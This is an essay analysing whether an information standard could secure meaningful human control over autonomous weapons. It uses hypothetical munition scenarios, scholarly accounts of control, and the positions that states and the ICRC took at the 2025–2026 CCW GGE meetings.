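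Suppose the commander wants her munition to destroy tanks and spare civilians. One tests for tracking by changing the facts and seeing whether the munition's behaviour changes as her reasons require. If a bus stops beside the tank and the munition breaks off, it has tracked her concern for civilians. If its sensors register only engine heat, it attacks anyway and fails the tracking test, even if she is watching and disapproves. One tests for tracing by looking for a person who understood that the munition could not recognise buses and accepted responsibility for using it near them. No such person exists if the engineers assumed commanders would keep it away from roads and the commander assumed it could recognise a bus.

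On this theory, the fact about the bus may have to reach the weapon rather than the commander. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends mainly on how well a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, and less on whether anyone is operating it. Tracing requires human knowledge, but one well-informed engineer might be enough. An information standard is rightly stricter on this point, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack.

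Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control should prevent breaches of IHL, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. The level of control they require, on a five-level scale, depends on the weapon and the setting, and information can lower it. They would let a program select targets if a person has confirmed that there are no civilians in a predictable battle area and approves each target. However much information was available, they would not let the weapon operate without human control. They also want more human control over weapons that loiter, swarm or rely on machine learning, because a commander can predict these least well.

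In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof examined how armed forces organise attacks in practice and argued that the debate concentrates too much on one operator and one weapon at the moment of attack. NATO divides targeting into six phases, from setting objectives to assessing the results. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may not see the target and may rely entirely on coordinates that other people have checked. In Ekelhof's view, people can control such an attack together even though none of them controls all of it.

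This fits the way testers, intelligence staff and commanders divide their knowledge. But it works for the pilot because someone has already examined the particular building, and nobody has done that for the vehicle a loitering munition will find. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar criticism of the "wider loop" approach, a Dutch position that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. They think it helps little with targets of opportunity and is deeply problematic where civilians are present.

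The ICRC's account is closest to existing law. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, its representative said that humans must control "the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack", which does not necessarily mean directly controlling the weapon. In its position paper, the ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. A commander who launches a munition that can strike eight vehicles therefore has to judge every possible strike before launch. Her control consists largely of an accurate forecast and the limits that make it possible, so this account relies on information more than the others do.

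### Four scenarios

The following cases separate what people know from what they can do. All four are hypothetical.

| Scenario | What the person knows | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Informed commander | The munition's error rates, current traffic, likely harm and purpose of the attack | Decide whether to launch, but not stop the munition during its one-hour flight |
| Operator with a stop button | What the button does | Cancel any strike within ten seconds of an alert |
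| Attack on a ship | The missile reacts only to one class of enemy frigate, and no civilian vessel is near | Set a ten-by-ten-kilometre search area and a five-minute limit before launch |
| Search of a city | Test results for armed drones that look for fighters, and a rough estimate of the number of fighters | Recall the drones at any time during six hours |

### Whether information is necessary

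Suppose the operator with the stop button receives 100 alerts from munitions in the busy district described earlier, where 81 of every 100 flagged vehicles are civilian. Each alert shows only a number and a countdown. If he cancels half of the strikes at random, the munitions attack 50 vehicles, of which about 40 are civilian. This halves the deaths, but about 81% of the strikes still hit civilians.

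The operator wants the munitions to hit military vehicles and spare the others, but he can only stop them. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?* cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of control, under which a controller can drive a thing into whichever of its normal states he wants. This requires an intention and the ability to carry it out. The page also cites Deane Baker, who points out that exerting control requires knowing how. The operator's button lets him prevent all the strikes, but he does not know when to use it.

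More time would not help an operator whose alert shows only a number. An informed operator can also fail if he has too little time. Human Rights Watch told states in May 2025 that a kill switch is meaningful only to the extent that its operator has time to intervene. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* criticises the idea that having an operator somewhere "in the kill chain" is enough, because such operators often have limited knowledge and little time, and the way a system presents information can bias them.

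There are two plausible counterexamples to the claim that control requires information. The first is a person who refuses every strike, who can prevent harm while knowing almost nothing but has given up using the weapon. The second is a commander whose C-RAM gun holds its fire when an airliner crosses its sector. She may never learn that the airliner was there, but on the tracking theory this is good control because the gun did what she wanted.

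The second example shows that a commander can leave many of the underlying facts to colleagues and some to the machine. But she needs good reason to believe that the gun receives flight paths and does not fire at aircraft following them, and someone must have tested this. If she switched it on without such reason, the airliner would survive only by luck. Control therefore seems to require that whoever decides to attack know enough to predict the consequences.

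### Whether information is sufficient

Information alone does not give a person control over an attack. A spy who stole a commander's briefing would know as much about the attack as the commander but have no control over it. It is less clear whether information is enough for meaningful control when the person who has it also decides whether to launch.

Suppose the informed commander knows from experience that during one flight in ten, civilians come so close to the target that she would call off the strike if she could. She judges that the expected military advantage justifies this risk. Even if her forecast is exactly right, she should expect about five such strikes in 50 launches. If a patrol radios twenty minutes after launch that families are approaching the target, she will know that this is one of those strikes but be unable to stop it.

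Pakistan told the GGE on 1 September that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is "an ability to act". The commander has taken care but lacks the capacity to act on what she learns.

Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell, yet most people would say that they control their guns. A shell usually lands within a minute or so, and little changes in that time. Being unable to intervene matters more as a weapon flies for longer and through busier places, because the information behind the decision to attack goes out of date.

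In the attack on the ship, the information can stay valid until the missile strikes. A merchant ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 3.1 kilometres in five minutes. If a patrol aircraft has just checked the search area and a 3.1-kilometre margin around it, no merchant ship at that speed can enter the search area before the missile hits a frigate or destroys itself. The aircraft has to check about 250 square kilometres. For a six-hour search of the same area, the margin would be about 222 kilometres and the aircraft would have to check more than 160,000 square kilometres. The commander would also need a wider margin for speedboats, and somebody would have to look for lifeboats.

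So a commander can control the effects of the short attack without being able to stop the missile. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records a similar view from Ireland, which said that weapons might need less direct control on the open sea than in cities. The ICRC would probably accept the attack, because a warship is military by nature, there are no civilians nearby and the missile destroys itself after five minutes. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not accept it, because nobody approves the particular target or supervises the missile. More information would not resolve that disagreement, since they also want a human moral agent to make the decision.

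Even here, the information is enough only because the commander could use it to choose the area and the time limit. If the manufacturer had fixed both at much larger values, she would have learned little from the same survey about what the missile might hit.

The search of the city fails for a different reason. It is generous to assume that testers could measure the drones' accuracy, and would find that the drones recognise 95% of fighters and mistake only one civilian in a thousand for a fighter. If such drones observe 20,000 people during the six hours, 50 of them fighters, they will flag about 48 fighters and 20 civilians. The commander can know these figures before launch, but she can't tell from them which people are civilians or whether a flagged fighter has just been wounded or put up his hands. The ICRC argues in its position paper that people in war move and behave in an infinite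 number of ways, which makes it difficult or impossible to design a target profile whose legal status will stay the same until the strike.

The commander can recall the drones, but over a whole city she is in much the same position as the operator with the stop button. To know when to recall them, she would need people to watch every video feed and examine every flagged person. If they did so in time to stop each strike, the drones would be almost remotely piloted.

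### The case for an information standard

Supporters of an information standard don't have to settle which account of control is correct, because all five accounts require someone to understand what the weapon will do. A standard would specify who that is and what they must understand.

An information standard also fits existing law better than a general duty of human control does. Britain acknowledged in May 2025 that IHL does not expressly require human control. But according to Varella, it said that people must be able to make informed judgements about using these weapons and to control their effects. On 1 September 2026, the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, proposed that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects in the "circumstances ruling at the time", partly by judging the setting and what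 the weapon can do. This is close to an information standard, and both quoted phrases come from Additional Protocol I. Governments that reject "human control" as a new legal concept would find it harder to object to wording they already use.

A standard for what a commander must know can apply to every weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons requires states to define them first, and the GGE spent years on this without settling how a definition applies when parts of a network change roles during an attack. The commander needs to know what the network might hit whether or not lawyers classify it as autonomous. The standard would require much more information for a swarm than for a rifle. A single sentence covering both would be vague, so states would still need detailed rules for particular weapons.

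The third argument concerns responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how a commander, a programmer, a manufacturer and a legal reviewer could each point to their own limited part in an unlawful strike and to the complexity of the weapon. A court might then be unable to show that any of them acted with the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a crime requires. An information standard would provide evidence of what the commander knew or, if she knew nothing, of who should have told her. Sri Lanka made a related point in the GGE, saying that liability for war crimes depends on a person's intent and knowledge, and that it will be very hard to attribute responsibility to a commander if control becomes a purely technical exercise.

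The standard would still leave some gaps in accountability. If everyone did their job properly and the munition still hit a bus, there may be no one who is criminally liable, although the state could still owe compensation.

### Blame and formality

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control. This is a problem for the third argument, because an information standard could assign responsibility to someone who had no such control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A junior operator who signed a twelve-page briefing could end up in this position. If the munition hit a clinic, his superiors could blame him because page nine of the briefing mentioned the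 risk.

The best reply is to divide the duties according to how much control each party has. *Meaningful human control*, an online guide to the concept, holds that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. By this principle, the operator answers for launching with the wrong software version, the commander for choosing the area, and the ministry for buying a munition that nobody can recall. The operator would answer for the clinic only if he could have refused to launch without being punished. This reply depends on how states write the rule, because the objection would be justified against a standard that applied only to the last person in the chain.

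A second worry is that the standard will become a formality. Writing about civilian systems, the EU's data protection supervisor warned that adding a human to an automated decision does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025). *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a person may be ineffective if the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities. Several delegations shared this worry about formality in September. Bangladesh did not want human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria wanted control, whether direct or indirect, to be sufficient for an informed human judgement.

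Experiments on automation bias suggest that an information standard could indeed become a formality. But a general duty of meaningful control is at least as open to this objection, since a ministry can declare its control meaningful and nobody can easily prove otherwise. An auditor can find out whether a commander knew how many civilian vehicles were in her search area by asking her. The information standard would be a formality mainly where her answer made no difference to whether the attack went ahead.

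### Legitimising weapons that states should ban

Human Rights Watch's experience with cluster munitions supports a more political objection. Defenders of cluster munitions often said that armed forces could use them safely against tanks in a desert, but states that had them used them repeatedly in cities and towns. The organisation's representative told the May 2025 meeting that she had seen the effects in populated areas. Something similar might happen with an information standard. A government that had written briefing procedures for anti-personnel drones, trained its officers and paid for the drones would have good reason to resist a ban, and could say that it already used them responsibly.

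Supporters of an information standard can reply that armed forces already use autonomous weapons without one, so introducing it would permit nothing new. A strict standard would also forbid the search of the city, because the commander cannot obtain the information she needs about the people there. States can also adopt both a standard and a ban.

The reply is convincing for weapons such as the Phalanx, which navies have used for decades and are not going to give up. It is less convincing for weapons that target people. Experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) in August said there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. States may still be able to ban these weapons without losing much military capability, as they did with blinding lasers, and a standard that allowed them in some conditions could end that chance. The strict standard also relies on commanders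 to judge honestly that they know too little, often under pressure to attack, whereas a ban takes the decision away from them.

The weapons could also end up with people not bound by military rules, such as criminal gangs, who would not prepare a briefing before an attack. The ICRC fears that police forces would use anti-personnel autonomous weapons and that armed groups would acquire and modify them.

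### Whether machines should decide to kill people

If an autonomous weapon never struck a civilian, a wounded soldier or anyone trying to surrender, the objections about error would disappear, and its user would need to know little more than that it worked. Many people would still think it wrong to send it out to kill. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that human dignity requires people to make the decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of others in war. In a joint appeal in August, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line.

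An information standard can improve what a commander knows about the weapon and the place, but it cannot answer the objection that she does not consider the particular person who dies. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) observes that users probably will not know who will be struck. Even with a perfect briefing, the commander would know how many deaths to expect but not why any particular person should be killed.

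Some people reject the objection itself. They can point out that, according to the ICRC's own position paper, a person always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Artillery crews also kill people they have never seen. A soldier may not care whether a person or a program selected him as a target, and might prefer the program if it makes fewer mistakes.

Defenders of the dignity objection can answer that an artillery crew fires at a chosen place because of what is there now, while a drone searching for people kills whoever later resembles its target profile. This difference is large in the six-hour search of a city but small in the five-minute attack at sea. The attack at sea also raises a problem for the ICRC's proposed ban, which covers target profiles that represent people but not those that represent ships. A frigate may have 200 sailors on board, and nobody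 has considered any of them individually either. The ICRC can defend the distinction on legal grounds, because a warship's status is far more stable than a person's, but it is harder to defend on grounds of dignity alone. Amoroso and Tamburrini's principle covers both cases, but it also forbids more.

### What states want

In September 2026 the governments and organisations in Geneva broadly took three positions, and they would treat the search of the city differently.

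Israel and Britain hold that people can exercise judgement through design, planning and measures taken before use. Their position resembles Ekelhof's, and designers, testers and planners would be the main people who need the information. It does not rule out the search in advance, though neither government said it would approve one. Britain expects people to judge the attack's anticipated effects, while Israel told the GGE that IHL does not require a human determination and that requiring one seems to contradict the idea of indirect control. Under the British view, a commander would therefore have a stronger claim to a proper briefing. Sri Lanka objected to the word "indirect" because it could reduce human control to programming before the mission.

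Pakistan and Ireland want people to make the judgement and to keep the ability to act on it. Both were among the 39 CCW parties behind Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Pakistan's main fear was that a determination made in advance could "become a substitute for the control rather than the reason for it". Under their approach, the city search would at least require someone who could learn that circumstances had changed and act in time. That person would have to keep receiving information after launch. The informed commander with no link to her munition would not meet this requirement if the law required her to reassess during the flight.

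The United States moved partly towards them that afternoon. It proposed that, where feasible, people should monitor the weapon and be able to stop or redirect a strike. Pakistan had already said that the two sides were perhaps closer than they appeared, because the United States also wanted people to act on their judgements. They still disagreed about cases in which intervention is not feasible. The United States would allow the attack to continue if the other rules were met, while Pakistan thought a military that could not act on its judgement might have to choose another weapon.

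The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would prohibit some weapons regardless of how much their users know. Under the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, the search of the city would be unlawful even with an excellent briefing. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, also welcomed a structure that combines prohibitions with regulations and emphasises the role of humans.

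These organisations still want users to be well informed about the weapons that remain. Stop Killer Robots told the GGE in March that its requirements on matters such as testing and training should become the basis for legal rules. Under the ICRC's proposed limits on targets, places and periods, most lawful attacks would resemble the one on the frigate, and a commander could learn what she needed to know using one patrol aircraft.
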